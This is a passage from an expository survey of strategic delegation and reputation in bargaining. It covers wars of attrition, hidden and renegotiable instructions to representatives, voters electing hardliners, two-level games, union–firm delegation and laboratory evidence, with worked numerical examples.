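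### Waiting for the other side to give way

In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) extended their earlier model to give bargainers more time, with commitments that lapse at random. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses, which economists call a war of attrition. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms.

Abreu and Gul (2000) found a similar standoff in *Bargaining and Reputation*, even though the ordinary bargainers in their model never bind themselves. A few people always demand a certain share and never accept less. Everyone else is flexible but can imitate them, and nobody can tell the two types apart by looking.

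Suppose each side demands α = 0.7 of a surplus of 1. Both discount at r = 0.1 per period, so a deal loses about a tenth of its value with each period of delay. Each side is truly immovable with probability z = 0.05. A flexible side can concede at any moment and take 1 − α = 0.3. It gets 0.7 if the other side concedes first, which is 2α − 1 = 0.4 more than it gets by conceding.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12*, describes the decision as weighing a prize against the cost of fighting for it. The prize is the 0.4. The cost is the interest a side loses by not taking the 0.3 now, which comes to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per period. Let λ be the rate at which the other side concedes. If λ × 0.4 were more than 0.03, everyone would wait, and if it were less, everyone would give up at once. In equilibrium, flexible sides are indifferent, so

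λ = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1) = 0.1 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.075.

Each side therefore has about a 7.5% chance of conceding in any period, if it has not done so already. The probability that it is still holding out at time t is e^(−0.075t). Only flexible people ever concede, and they make up 95% of each side, so this probability can fall no lower than 0.05. It gets there when

T = −ln(0.05)/0.075 ≈ 40 periods.

By then every flexible bargainer has given up, so anyone still holding out is certainly immovable. Before that, the chance that an opponent who is still holding out is immovable rises gradually, from 5% at the start to about 22% after 20 periods and 47% after 30. Most standoffs end much earlier because either side may concede. Half are over within five periods, and only about one in twenty lasts beyond 20.

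A flexible side expects 0.3, the payoff from conceding immediately, because the chance of winning 0.7 by holding out is exactly offset by the loss from waiting. An even split would give each side 0.5, so a little over 0.4 of the surplus is lost. Hardly any of this loss comes from breakdown, since the two sides fail to agree only if both are truly immovable, which happens in one dispute in 400. In the one-shot game, with the same demand of 70 out of 100, bargaining broke down 16% of the time, but each side still got 42 on average.

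Even if immovable people were much rarer, at one in a thousand on each side, a flexible side would still expect to get 0.3, and the standoff could last 92 periods instead of 40.

Abreu and Gul show that offering the opponent 0.6 in the hope of settling fails when both sides can make offers frequently. Someone who changes his demand reveals that he is flexible, while his opponent may still be immovable. The opponent then has a strong reason to keep holding out, and the one who moved soon ends up with about 0.3 anyway. This result does not depend on who makes offers or in what order, but it does depend on immovable people never accepting less than they demand. If some of them demanded 0.7 but would accept four-fifths of that, a low offer could be worth trying, and the details of the procedure might matter again.

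Opening with a more modest demand does help. Suppose the first side asks for 0.55, the second still asks for 0.7, and an opponent who hears either demand thinks there is a 5% chance that it comes from someone immovable. The demands now overlap by only 0.25. The second side could have 0.45 by conceding, so it loses 0.045 for each period it waits, and the first side must concede at a rate of 0.045/0.25 = 0.18 to make the wait worthwhile. The second side need concede only at a rate of 0.03/0.25 = 0.12. As Levin (2006) explains in *Bargaining and Reputation*, his notes on the model, conceding at a faster rate makes a side's continued silence more convincing. The first side would therefore prove itself immovable after about 17 periods and the second after 25.

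The two sides must reach that point together. If the first side got there early, the second would give up at that moment, and the first, foreseeing this, would stop conceding just beforehand. To make up for its slower start, the second side concedes immediately with probability 63%. The first side then expects 0.46, more than the 0.3 it would have got by demanding 0.7, and the second expects 0.45.

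If the immovable people are one in a thousand, the chance of immediate concession rises to 90%. Abreu and Gul prove that delay vanishes as immovable people become rarer still, provided there are enough different stubborn demands to imitate. The shares then depend only on patience. Two equally patient sides get half each, and one with half the other's discount rate gets two-thirds. Waste therefore persists only if a bargainer cannot convincingly be stubborn about a reasonable demand. That may be fairly common, given Schelling's point that people believe a refusal based on principle more readily than one based on an odd-looking number.

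Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory game that included obstinate players. Subjects imitated these players, as the theory predicts, although some conceded in their opening demands. The field evidence is more mixed. Wolitzky reports that strikes over union contracts seem to be more frequent and longer when the parties know less about each other, which fits the idea that uncertainty causes delay. But one side rarely surrenders completely. Strikes tend to end in compromise, and records of offers, such as those from eBay, show people splitting the difference. These records show both more compromise and more permanent disagreement than the model predicts.

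A principal gains nothing by giving its representative truly irrevocable orders if the other side cannot distinguish them from a pretense. In the 0.7 example, a side that truly cannot concede expects 0.2997, slightly less than a side that only pretends, because it cannot accept the 0.3 even when its opponent turns out to be unable to concede either.

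## Does a hard instruction bind if the other side cannot see it?

Schelling's buyer gets the house for $16,000 only if the seller believes that the agent cannot pay more. Most representatives' orders are private, so the other side hears about them only from the representative, who has reason to exaggerate. Even genuine orders may not last, because a principal who can reach the representative can change them. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, observe that almost all applications of the theory assume that everyone can see the contracts, although in most real transactions outsiders cannot.

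### Why a secret order should change nothing

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, formalized the objection. The other side cannot react to an order it cannot see, so it behaves the same way whether the order is hard or soft. The principal can therefore do no better than tell the representative to respond as the principal would. If everyone works this out, delegation does not change the outcome.

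In a simple example, two competing firms face a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the owners run the firms themselves, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now one owner publicly and irrevocably orders her manager to produce 6. The rival's best response is to cut back to 3, so the price is 3 and she earns 18. If she gives the same order in secret, the rival still produces 4, the price is 2 and she earns only 12.

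The rival will not believe in an order of 6 that he cannot see. If he expected it and cut back to 3, the owner would do better to secretly change the order to 4.5, which would earn her 20.25. He can foresee this. The only outputs consistent with this reasoning are 4 each, which the owners would have chosen anyway.

Katz found that hidden contracts produce the same set of equilibrium outcomes as no delegation. This holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing a representative, and that the principal and representative have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. The principal must then include terms that make the representative work or protect him from risk, and those terms may also serve as a commitment. For example, a house buyer cannot read the estate agent's contract but can guess that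 it includes a commission. Such a commitment does not always help the principal. An agent on a 3 per cent commission is eager to close, so a buyer who guesses the terms will expect concessions.

### When the other side can see only that there is a representative

Hidden instructions can have more effect when one side moves first and the other responds. In an example from Koçkesen and Ok, a proposer can offer a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself accepts $1, so he offers $1. In another equilibrium, she would refuse $1, so he offers $5. Theorists normally dismiss this equilibrium because she would accept $1 if he actually offered it. But Katz's result does not rule it out, and a representative whose pay depends on refusing $1 would refuse it.

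Suppose the proposer can either offer $5 and keep $1 or offer $1 and keep $5, and the responder can hire a representative for a small fee. A tough contract pays the representative only if he refuses the $1 offer or accepts the $5 offer. A weak contract pays him only if he accepts whatever the proposer offers. The proposer sees that the responder has hired someone but cannot see the contract. Offering $5 earns the proposer $1 under either contract. Offering $1 earns him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so it is worth doing only if he thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the contract is weak.

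This leaves two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the responder does not hire a representative because the proposer would assume that any representative has a weak contract. In the second, she hires one on a tough contract and the proposer offers $5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the first kind makes little sense. A representative with a weak contract does what the responder would have done herself for free, so she would have no reason to pay him. A proposer who meets a representative should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. They prove a similar result for a wide class of games in which people take turns, provided that the fee is low enough and the principal has something to gain in some equilibrium where the other side acts sensibly throughout.

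The argument assumes that the principal has no other reason to hire a representative. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the representative's job takes no effort and that he knows nothing the principal does not. But people also hire representatives to save time or because they dislike haggling, so an opponent who sees a lawyer may conclude that the principal is busy rather than that the lawyer has hard instructions.

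In Fershtman and Gneezy's ultimatum experiment, responders who delegated under a hidden contract got a smaller share than those who played for themselves, because proposers thought the delegate was more willing to accept a tough offer. Perhaps they assumed that a hired delegate would take a stingy offer less personally. Proposers also gained when they used delegates of their own, so delegation favoured the proposer whichever side used it. The responders' losses count against Koçkesen and Ok's idea that hiring someone is enough to suggest toughness. They also do not fit neatly with Katz's result, which implies that a hidden contract should make no difference.

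A hard instruction may bind even if the other side can only partly see it. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which even unobservable delegation helps a principal who could have played in person. The possible benefit depends on whether the principal gives the representative incentives or instructions, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

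In the $6 game, suppose the proposer assumes that the contract is weak but has some probability p of seeing it before he makes his offer. Ignoring the fee, a tough contract earns the responder $5 with probability p and nothing otherwise, while a weak one earns her $1 for certain. If p is above one in five, she does better with the tough contract, even though the proposer expects a weak one. The proposer can work this out too, so he should offer $5 even when he has not seen the contract. An order therefore does not have to be public in this game, as long as it is reasonably likely to leak. Repeated bargaining can have a similar effect, because a representative who keeps turning down low offers gives later opponents some evidence of his orders.

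The other side must at least be able to confirm that there is a representative, and that is not always possible. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an ultimatum experiment in which the proposer could let a third party choose the offer. The proposer could send any message about who had chosen it, and the responder could not check. A significant number of proposers chose the offer themselves and claimed to have delegated the choice.

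### Changing the orders when the deal is about to fail

Publishing the orders does not help if the principal can cancel them. As Schelling pointed out, the other side can refuse the terms and wait for her to give way, which she will want to do if the alternative is no deal. Koçkesen and Ok avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can renegotiate the contract once the game has begun.

*Delegated bargaining and renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) models a seller who can bargain with a buyer face to face or hire an intermediary, who can interrupt the talks to renegotiate his own contract. Bester and Sákovics show that the time renegotiation takes preserves part of the commitment.

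Suppose a seller and a buyer are dividing 100, and the seller has ordered her intermediary to take no less than 55. The buyer can force a renegotiation in which the seller removes this limit, but the interruption reduces the total to 90, which they then split evenly. He would get 45, the same as if he had agreed at once. Since he gains nothing by waiting, the seller can get 55 instead of the 50 she would have got in person.

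An order to take no less than 70 would backfire. The buyer would rather force the interruption and get 45 than accept 30, and the seller would also get 45, less than she would have got without an intermediary. The cost of changing an order therefore limits how high a minimum the seller can usefully set, much as the size of the forfeit did in Schelling's bet example. If an interruption cost only 5 per cent, the highest useful minimum would be 52.5.

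In Bester and Sákovics's model, delegation always brings gains when the players are sufficiently patient. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* also extends the model to a market in which people search for trading partners, and finds smaller gains where search is more efficient. Presumably a buyer who can quickly find another seller does not have to accept the intermediary's price or the delay.

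Schelling's remedy was to make the principal unreachable, but reputation is a less drastic one. Cai and Cont point out that a seller may refuse to renegotiate if her delegate makes repeated sales to different customers or if she employs several delegates in similar sales. Giving way to one customer would be expensive because others would expect the same treatment, whereas someone selling a single house has no such reason to stand firm.

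Cai and Cont also note that when secret renegotiation is possible, contracts usually keep some commitment power only if the principal and the representative have different information. This is probably because a principal who cannot see the other side's position has trouble telling whether a request for softer orders is justified. For example, a representative who reports that the buyer will not go above 50 may be right, or may just want to finish early.

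A contract can also be designed to resist renegotiation. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz propose one in which the principal discloses signals to the agent that let her punish an attempt to renegotiate. It needs no outside enforcement, and they say it could be implemented with existing techniques for smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically.

### Keeping the other side guessing

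*Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining* (Konrad and Thum, 2020) shows how the other side's uncertainty can help the principal, unlike in the cases so far. A buyer and a seller know each other's valuations but may send delegates whose limits are uncertain but on average match the principal's. A principal who uses such a delegate gains from opacity, meaning that the other side cannot tell which limit it faces.

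Suppose the buyer values an asset at 100, it is worth nothing to the seller, and the seller names one final price. If the buyer comes in person, the seller asks for 100, or just under, and takes everything. Now the buyer sends a delegate who is equally likely to value the asset at 100 − a or 100 + a. The seller has two sensible prices. Asking for 100 − a is safe, since either kind of delegate would pay it. Asking for 100 + a is a gamble that succeeds half the time, so it brings in 50 + a/2 on average. The safe price is at least as good when

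100 − a ≥ 50 + a/2, or a ≤ 33.3.

The buyer does best when a is 33.3, or slightly less so that the seller is not tempted to gamble. The seller then asks for about 67, the delegate always accepts, and the buyer gains about 33 without sending someone tougher on average. If a were 40, the seller would gamble by asking for 140. Half the time the delegate would refuse, and the other half the delegate would pay 140 for something worth 100 to the buyer.

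In this example, a tough delegate would help the principal much more if the seller could see that he was tough. If the seller knew for certain that the delegate would pay no more than 10, he would ask for 10. Opacity is useful mainly to a principal who cannot prove that her delegate is tough. Even then, the seller must believe that a tough delegate is a real possibility and have a rough idea of how tough.

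Konrad and Thum find many equilibria when both sides can use opaque delegates. In a large set of them, the buyer does better than without delegation and a sale is no less likely. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) also reports equilibria in which the talks may fail.

Lamprecht and Thum apply the idea to a good that benefits two parties, such as climate protection. One party can produce it more cheaply, and the other makes a final offer to pay for more of it. The lower-cost party sends a delegate who is equally likely to find each extra unit politically harmful or politically rewarding. For example, a politician may fear for her re-election or feel strongly about the environment. Lamprecht and Thum think a long career gradually reveals such motives, which makes a newcomer with no track record strategically useful. A decision procedure for a group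 of delegates could create the same uncertainty.

In the model, the two sides always reach agreement, even when both delegate, but they produce less of the good than would be best for them together. The party making the offer has to compensate a reluctant delegate for every additional unit, so it has reason to ask for fewer. As with the two towns' embankment, counting failed negotiations would not reveal the loss.

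### What the representative wants

Even if a principal can make tough orders believable, she still has to get her representative to act in her interest. Cai and Cont study a seller who hires a delegate without knowing how much the buyer is willing to pay. The delegate learns this when he meets the buyer. If the seller also knew it, she could order him to get exactly that price and take the whole surplus. Since she doesn't, she sets a minimum price and pays him a commission on anything above it.

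The trade-off is easy to calculate if the good costs the seller nothing and the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Suppose the delegate and buyer bargain on equal terms and the commission is small enough to ignore. If the buyer's valuation is above the minimum price, they settle halfway between the two.

| Minimum price | Buyers who reach a deal | Average price when they do | Seller's average revenue |
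|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 80% | 40 | 32 |
| 33.3 | 67% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 50% | 62.5 | 31.3 |

The best minimum is 33.3, which raises her revenue by a third. It also prevents a third of the possible sales, all of which would have been profitable. This destroys only about 11 per cent of the total surplus, because the buyers it excludes value the good least.

In one of Cai and Cont's numerical examples, which also includes the delegate's effort, the delegate and buyer fail to agree 39 per cent of the time. About 16 per cent of the surplus is lost, while the seller earns over 65 per cent more than she would without using the contract strategically. The talks fail even though both the delegate and the buyer know that a deal would be worthwhile, because the contract gives the delegate no reason to make it. The seller then has good reason to reconsider, so Cai and Cont have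 to assume that she cannot.

They think car dealerships work this way. Salesmen typically earn 25–30 per cent of the gross profit on each car, measured from the dealer's invoice price. But manufacturers refund dealers 2–3 per cent of that price when a car sells and give other rebates, so the dealer's real cost is lower. A salesman paid this way treats the invoice price as a minimum, even though the dealer could still profit from selling below it. This fits the model well, although a dealer might also use invoice prices because they are convenient or hide the true margin from the staff.

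The right minimum also depends on the kind of effort the seller wants. If effort makes the delegate a better bargainer, sellers who set high minimums pay low commissions, because either a minimum or a commission can raise the price. The most capable delegates get more discretion and a larger stake in the outcome. If effort brings in more customers, minimums and commissions may move together or in opposite directions.

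Representatives often know more than their principals about whether a deal is worth making. Kosterina (2021), in *Delegated Bargaining*, considers an agent, such as a diplomat or a division manager, who knows what agreement would cost but whose preferences differ slightly from the principal's. The model has some equilibria with immediate agreement and others with wasteful delay. In the equilibria with delay, the opponent's terms are accepted at once in a block of cases and only gradually in the rest.

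A representative may also hold out to impress the principal. *Bargaining on Behalf of a Constituency* (Cai 2000) models a group that elects a representative and can keep or replace him after the first stage of the talks. He and the other side have full information about each other, so they could settle at once. But the members cannot tell directly whether he is a good representative, and he can use delay to persuade them that he is. Cai concludes that the relationship between the representative and his group can by itself make bargaining severely inefficient. The delay looks like a hard instruction to an outsider, although the members may never have given one and the delay may leave them worse off.

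The model has a continuum of equilibria, so this conclusion depends on a strong restriction on which ones to consider. *Bargaining on behalf of a constituency* applies it to labour negotiations, including the bitter United Auto Workers strike of 1945–46.

Some experimental evidence supports the view that representatives themselves make agreement harder. Schotter and colleagues (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, asked why face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but seems to break down often in the real world. They suspected that this was because agents, rather than principals, usually do the bargaining outside the laboratory. In their experiment, inefficiency rose substantially when agents bargained. This could happen because principals set minimums that were too high or because agents pursued aims of their own, so the result does not by itself confirm Schelling's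 account.

Representatives may not follow orders in the way the theory assumes. In the experiment in *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set limits on what an intermediary could offer. The limits ruled out offers beyond them, but otherwise affected the intermediaries much as a non-binding suggestion did. The intermediaries seem to have treated an order partly as a hint about what the proposer wanted. If a principal sets an extreme minimum purely as a bargaining tactic, her representative may therefore take it as her real wish and aim even higher.

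## Do voters, unions and governments choose hardliners to bargain for them?

Voters cannot pay a president a commission or forbid him to sign a deal below a set minimum. They can only choose among the candidates, so a voter who wants leverage in foreign negotiations has to vote for someone whose views differ from her own.

Most models focus on the median voter, who has as many voters on one side of her as on the other. If opinions lie along a single line, the candidate she prefers will normally win a two-way contest, so her choice can represent the electorate's. She does best to choose the candidate who will negotiate the deal she likes most, and that may be someone who wants agreement less than she does.

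### Voting for someone less green than oneself

Suppose two countries can each make one large cut in emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 and is worth 4 to the median voter in each country, since the pollution crosses the border. If both governments share their median voter's view, both make the cut without a treaty, and each median voter gains 4 + 4 − 3 = 5.

Now country A elects a politician who thinks a cut is worth only 1, so he will not spend 3 to make one. B's government still makes its own cut and would pay up to 4 for A to make one too. A's politician would accept anything above 2. If they settle halfway, B pays 3. A's median voter then gets 4 + 4 − 3 + 3 = 8, and B's gets 4 + 4 − 3 − 3 = 2.

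If both countries elect such politicians, a cut is worth only 2 to the two governments together, less than it costs, so they make no deal and both median voters get nothing. Without negotiations, voters would not be tempted to elect such politicians. A's indifferent politician would still refuse to cut, but nobody would pay him to change his mind, and A's median voter would get 4 instead of 5.

Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, reach both conclusions in a more general model. If the pollution is fully "global", voters choose politicians who ignore the environment altogether, and the treaty these politicians sign achieves nothing. If voters know that governments cannot negotiate, politicians can be greener, the damage lower and the median voter better off than if negotiation were possible.

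The outcome is less bleak in the small example above. If B elects an indifferent politician, A's median voter gets 2 by electing a like-minded one and nothing by copying B. Other assumptions also soften the result. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* considers two unequal countries that cannot pay each other. Voters in one elect a government greener than the median voter, voters in the other elect a less green one, and the treaty still cuts pollution by more than the countries would without cooperating.

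Voters may even elect enthusiasts for local spending, depending on who pays for it. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, argue that sharing the cost of local projects creates conflict between districts in the legislature. Suppose two towns each want a park and split the total cost of both parks equally. A park of size g costs g and is worth ln g to the median voter of its own town. Legislators choose the park sizes that maximize their own combined satisfaction.

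A legislator who values parks t times as much as his median voter gets his town a park of size g = t, because that size maximizes t ln g − g. The median voter pays only half the cost, so her payoff, ln t − t/2, is greatest at t = 2. Both towns therefore elect legislators who value parks twice as much as the median voters do, which makes both parks twice the efficient size and leaves each median voter worse off by about 0.31. If both towns used both parks equally, the median voters would have no reason to elect someone who values parks more than they do.

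The towns with the embankment instead sent people who undervalued it, because their negotiators also decided who paid. When the split is fixed, a town can't lower its share by seeming indifferent. Cheikbossian (2015) likewise finds that strategic delegation to a central government can produce too much or too little public spending, depending on how the districts share the costs.

### How many votes does a deal need?

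An agreement between two sides needs both of them, however reluctant their representatives are, but in a legislature that decides by majority, the others can leave a reluctant member out. Harstad (2010), in *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, weighs these two considerations against each other.

In a simple example, three districts are considering a project worth 6 to each. The winning coalition can tax any district outside it by up to 3, and its members split their combined gains, including the tax, equally. Whoever forms the coalition picks the delegates who value the project most, because they need the least compensation. Districts A and B send delegates who also value the project at 6, and C is choosing among three candidates.

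| C's delegate values the project at | C's gain if two votes are enough | C's gain if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 6 on average | 6 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 4.67 |

If two votes are enough, a delegate who values the project at 4 is left out of the coalition and C pays the tax. If all three must agree, the delegates split a combined gain of 16, by their own valuations, into equal shares of 5.33. C's delegate gets only 4 from the project, so the others pay him 1.33. C itself values the project at 6, so it gains 7.33. A delegate who values the project at 8 secures a place in the majority coalition, but under unanimity he has to pay the others because he gains more from the project than they do. Under majority rule, C would do best with a delegate who values the project at just over 6, who would be sure of a place and would gain C about 7.5.

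Harstad's model has many districts and allows for uncertainty about the project's value. In the model, a larger majority requirement leads districts to choose more reluctant delegates because, as the table suggests, a place in the coalition is worth less when there are fewer outsiders to tax and more members sharing the proceeds. Limits on what a majority can take from a minority have the same effect. So do stable coalitions that last from one issue to the next, because enthusiasm for a particular project then does less to get a delegate into the coalition.

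This complicates an old argument for unanimity. The economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that any smaller majority would ignore the costs to everyone else and approve too many projects. Harstad agrees that unanimity is best if districts send delegates who share their views. But under unanimity, districts choose more reluctant delegates, who approve too few projects. The best rule is a smaller majority at which the two errors cancel, though delegates are still somewhat more reluctant than their voters.

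Harstad cites the European Union as evidence. Many observers consider the Council more attached to the status quo than the Commission or the Parliament. The Council usually needs unanimity or a large majority, while the other two decide by simple majority. This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because Council members are national ministers, who have other reasons to resist giving power to Brussels.

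Ministers also make decisions at home, which limits how far voters will depart from their own views when choosing one. Harstad gives the example of a minister chosen for his views on liberalizing agriculture, who will bring the same views to domestic decisions. The more domestic decisions he makes, the more voters lose by choosing someone unlike themselves. If that loss is very large, they send people much like themselves, and unanimity works as well as Wicksell hoped. The same concern should make voters wary of electing a hardline president merely to win one negotiation.

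### Leaders who need approval at home

A leader may also be unable to concede because somebody at home has to approve the deal. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Robert Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game. The leader bargains with a foreign government and must then get the result past a legislature, a party or the public. Putnam calls the deals that would pass the "win-set". A small win-set makes it less likely that any deal suits both countries, but it also lets a leader say truthfully that worse terms would be rejected at home. In political science, the Schelling conjecture is the idea that this constraint helps him in the negotiation.

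Suppose a foreign government makes a final offer on how to divide 100. The home leader would accept 30, but his legislature insists on 50, so the foreign government offers 50, which is 20 more than he would have got without the constraint. If the legislature insisted on more than the foreign government would give, there would be no deal and the constraint would gain him nothing.

Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, found that a hawkish legislature helps the leader only if it is not too hawkish. They also showed that an election between signing and ratification can cause an agreement to fail, because the negotiators do not know who will vote on it. In the same example, suppose there is a chance q that the election produces a legislature that insists on 70. If the foreign government offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If it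 offers 50, it keeps 50 only if the hawks lose, so it expects 50(1 − q), which is more than 30 whenever q is below 0.4. If the hawks have a 30 per cent chance of winning, the foreign government therefore offers 50, and ratification fails 30 per cent of the time. If they have a 50 per cent chance, it offers 70 and the treaty always passes.

*International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Ahmer Tarar, 2001) examines negotiations in which both leaders need domestic approval. How much a leader gains from a constraint then depends on how constrained the other leader is. If two countries are dividing 100 units, a legislature that insists on 60 helps its leader against an unconstrained opponent, but if the opponent's parliament insists on 50, no treaty can pass both.

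Ratification rules are strategic delegation only in a loose sense, since countries rarely write them with a particular negotiation in mind. The United States, for example, has required two-thirds of the Senate to approve treaties since the eighteenth century. A leader can still use such a rule as leverage, and can exaggerate how strict the legislature will be, even if nobody chose the rule for that purpose.

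In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli study leaders who would get a larger share of the gains from war than of its costs. Suppose two equal countries each have an even chance of winning a war. The winner takes 20 from the loser, and fighting costs each side 5. An ordinary citizen expects 10 − 10 − 5 = −5 from war and prefers peace. A leader who counts gains double expects 20 − 10 − 5 = 5 and prefers to fight.

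The other country would pay up to 5 to avoid the war. If the leader also counts payments double, he will accept 2.5, so his citizens gain at least 2.5 by electing him. But if both countries elect such leaders, each leader expects 5 from war and neither will pay for peace. The countries fight, and the citizens of each lose 5. Jackson and Morelli similarly conclude that citizens may want a biased leader for the concessions he can extract, and that this can lead to war.

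### Unions and firms

In wage talks, both sides usually bargain through representatives. In Chatterjee and Saha's earlier model of a single firm, hardline representatives on both sides reduce output so much that the shareholders and the union cannot both gain. *Bilateral Delegation in Duopoly Wage and Employment Bargaining* (Chatterjee and Saha, 2016) shows that both can gain when two firms compete.

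Shareholders set their manager's bonus, and workers decide how much their union leader should care about wages relative to jobs. Each side wants a representative who will bargain hard over pay, which reduces output, but also wants to take business and jobs from the rival firm, which increases output. The stronger party keeps more of any extra business, so it cares more about expansion, while the weaker party concentrates on bargaining hard. The weaker party's representative therefore restrains competition between the firms.

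In one numerical example, a firm's shareholders and its workers, whose union has equal bargaining power, get 0.056 each if neither side delegates. If both delegate, the shareholders get 0.068 and the workers 0.057. They gain at customers' expense, because output falls by about a quarter, close to the level that a cartel of the two firms would produce. Both sides gain only if the union has between 43 and 52 per cent of the bargaining power.

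Outside that range, the stronger party is worse off when both sides delegate. A union with 80 per cent of the power gets 0.089 without delegation but only 0.037 if both sides delegate. It would do slightly better, at 0.041, by not changing its own leader's incentives. Chatterjee and Saha therefore predict that very powerful unions and very powerful shareholders will not send hardliners, but that the weaker parties they bargain with will. To reach this result, they assume that the two firms decide together whether to delegate, and that the two unions do the same.

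A cited report on the American medical industry describes companies that tie managers' bonuses mainly to annual profit and productivity, which discourages hiring and higher pay. These bonuses fit the theory of strategic delegation, but a company with no union might pay its managers the same way.

### Leverage or shared views?

The political evidence has the same problem. Voters who elect a hardliner may be moderates who want leverage in bargaining, or they may be hardliners themselves. To find out which, researchers have to compare the representative's views with those of the people who voted for him.

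Northern Ireland is probably the best-known case. Under the 1998 peace agreement, unionist parties, which want to remain in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalist parties, which want a united Ireland. In the 2003 Assembly election, the more hardline party on each side overtook its moderate rival. The Democratic Unionist Party passed the Ulster Unionists, and Sinn Féin passed the Social Democratic and Labour Party. Peace appeared to have made voters more extreme.

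Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary (2009), in *Extremist Outbidding in Ethnic Party Systems Is Not Inevitable*, argue that it had not. They call the winners "tribune parties", after the Roman officials who defended the common people. On their account, voters wanted the most forceful defender of their community inside the shared government, but did not want that government to fail. This is close to what the theory predicts. Harstad's reasoning helps explain why it happened there, since the rules required both communities' consent and nobody could easily leave the hardliners out.

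However, Mitchell and colleagues also describe the hardline parties as moderating their policies while staying firm on identity. A moderate voter might therefore have switched to Sinn Féin partly because its policies had become closer to her own views. Researchers also cannot fully separate a wish for better terms from pride in having a strong voice by using survey answers about who speaks most effectively for a community.

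### An election in the laboratory

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that tracked both the votes and what the winners did. In it, 630 students from five German universities played a game modelled on climate summits. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in at least half of its total starting money, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it.

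In fifteen groups of six players and fifteen groups of 18, everyone decided for themselves. Another fifteen groups of 18 were divided into six "countries" of three people, and one member of each country decided for all three. Each group played three games. The computer picked the representatives at random for the first game, and the countries could then re-elect or replace them. In most groups, players also wrote short pledges about what they would do if elected.

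Milinski and colleagues classed players who gave less than half of their money as selfish. Selfish players were most common among the representatives. Representatives whom their countries re-elected after the first game had given significantly less than those voted out. After the second game this difference was no longer significant, but players who pledged to be selfish were more likely to win the election. Of the 42 selfish representatives who won re-election, 34 stayed selfish in the next game.

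The selfish players earned more than the fair ones, often because the fair ones covered their shortfall. In one group, three selfish players gave a total of €44 instead of their fair share of €60, and the other three paid the missing €16. The group met its target, but the selfish players kept about €25 each and the fair ones less than €15. Milinski and colleagues call this extortion. The fair players know they will probably lose everything if they refuse to pay more, even though the selfish players make no threat.

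Across all three kinds of group, fair players covered the whole shortfall in 73 of 135 games. A group with a selfish member can reach its target only if somebody else gives extra, so the change between games is more informative than this total. Fair players gave more from one game to the next, while selfish players did not significantly change what they gave. In the groups with representatives, the others covered the shortfall in four of 15 groups in the first game and in ten by the third.

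Hard representatives still left their groups worse off. Over the three games, the groups with representatives contributed less towards the target than the groups of six and earned less on average. In the first game, only 33 per cent of them reached the target, compared with 60 per cent of the groups of six. But the computer had chosen those first representatives at random, so the voters could not have caused that difference. People seem to become more competitive when they act for others who are watching.

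Players mostly voted for candidates like themselves, which gives only limited support to strategic delegation. Those who had written selfish pledges voted for selfish candidates 71 per cent of the time and for fair ones 10 per cent of the time. Those who had written fair pledges voted for fair candidates 79 per cent of the time and for selfish ones 15 per cent of the time. (The remaining votes went to candidates whom the researchers could not classify.) If many fair-minded people had wanted a tough representative, far more of them should have voted for selfish candidates.

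The pledges are an imperfect guide to players' own preferences, though, because they describe how a player would act as a representative. Someone who would give a fair share of her own money might still promise to hold back her country's money. A better test would first record what people do on their own behalf and then see whom they elect.

Voters do not always prefer selfish leaders. In an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), members of a single group elected a leader to set everyone's contributions to a public good. They chose generous leaders and replaced those who did not bring about full contributions, and the good was fully provided. The leader had no other group to bargain with, but selfishness could still be profitable within the group, and in some cases a bare majority exploited everyone else's contributions.

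Whether extortion succeeds also depends on how the other side responds. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, found that people punished an extortionate partner by refusing to cooperate fully, even when this reduced their own earnings. Extortion therefore earned less than generosity. Milinski and colleagues suggest that people gave in more readily in the climate game because refusal put all their remaining money at risk. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, offer a more general condition. In their experiment, extortion worked only in games where giving in could be part of an equilibrium, and it destroyed cooperation in the others.

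### Hawks who make peace

Hardliners may find it easier to reach an agreement as far as domestic politics is concerned, although the discussion so far has assumed that they find it harder. Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, and that record protected him from accusations of weakness when he visited China in 1972. Kenneth Schultz (2005) argues in *The Politics of Risking Peace* that hawks are better placed domestically than doves to make the first move towards a rival.

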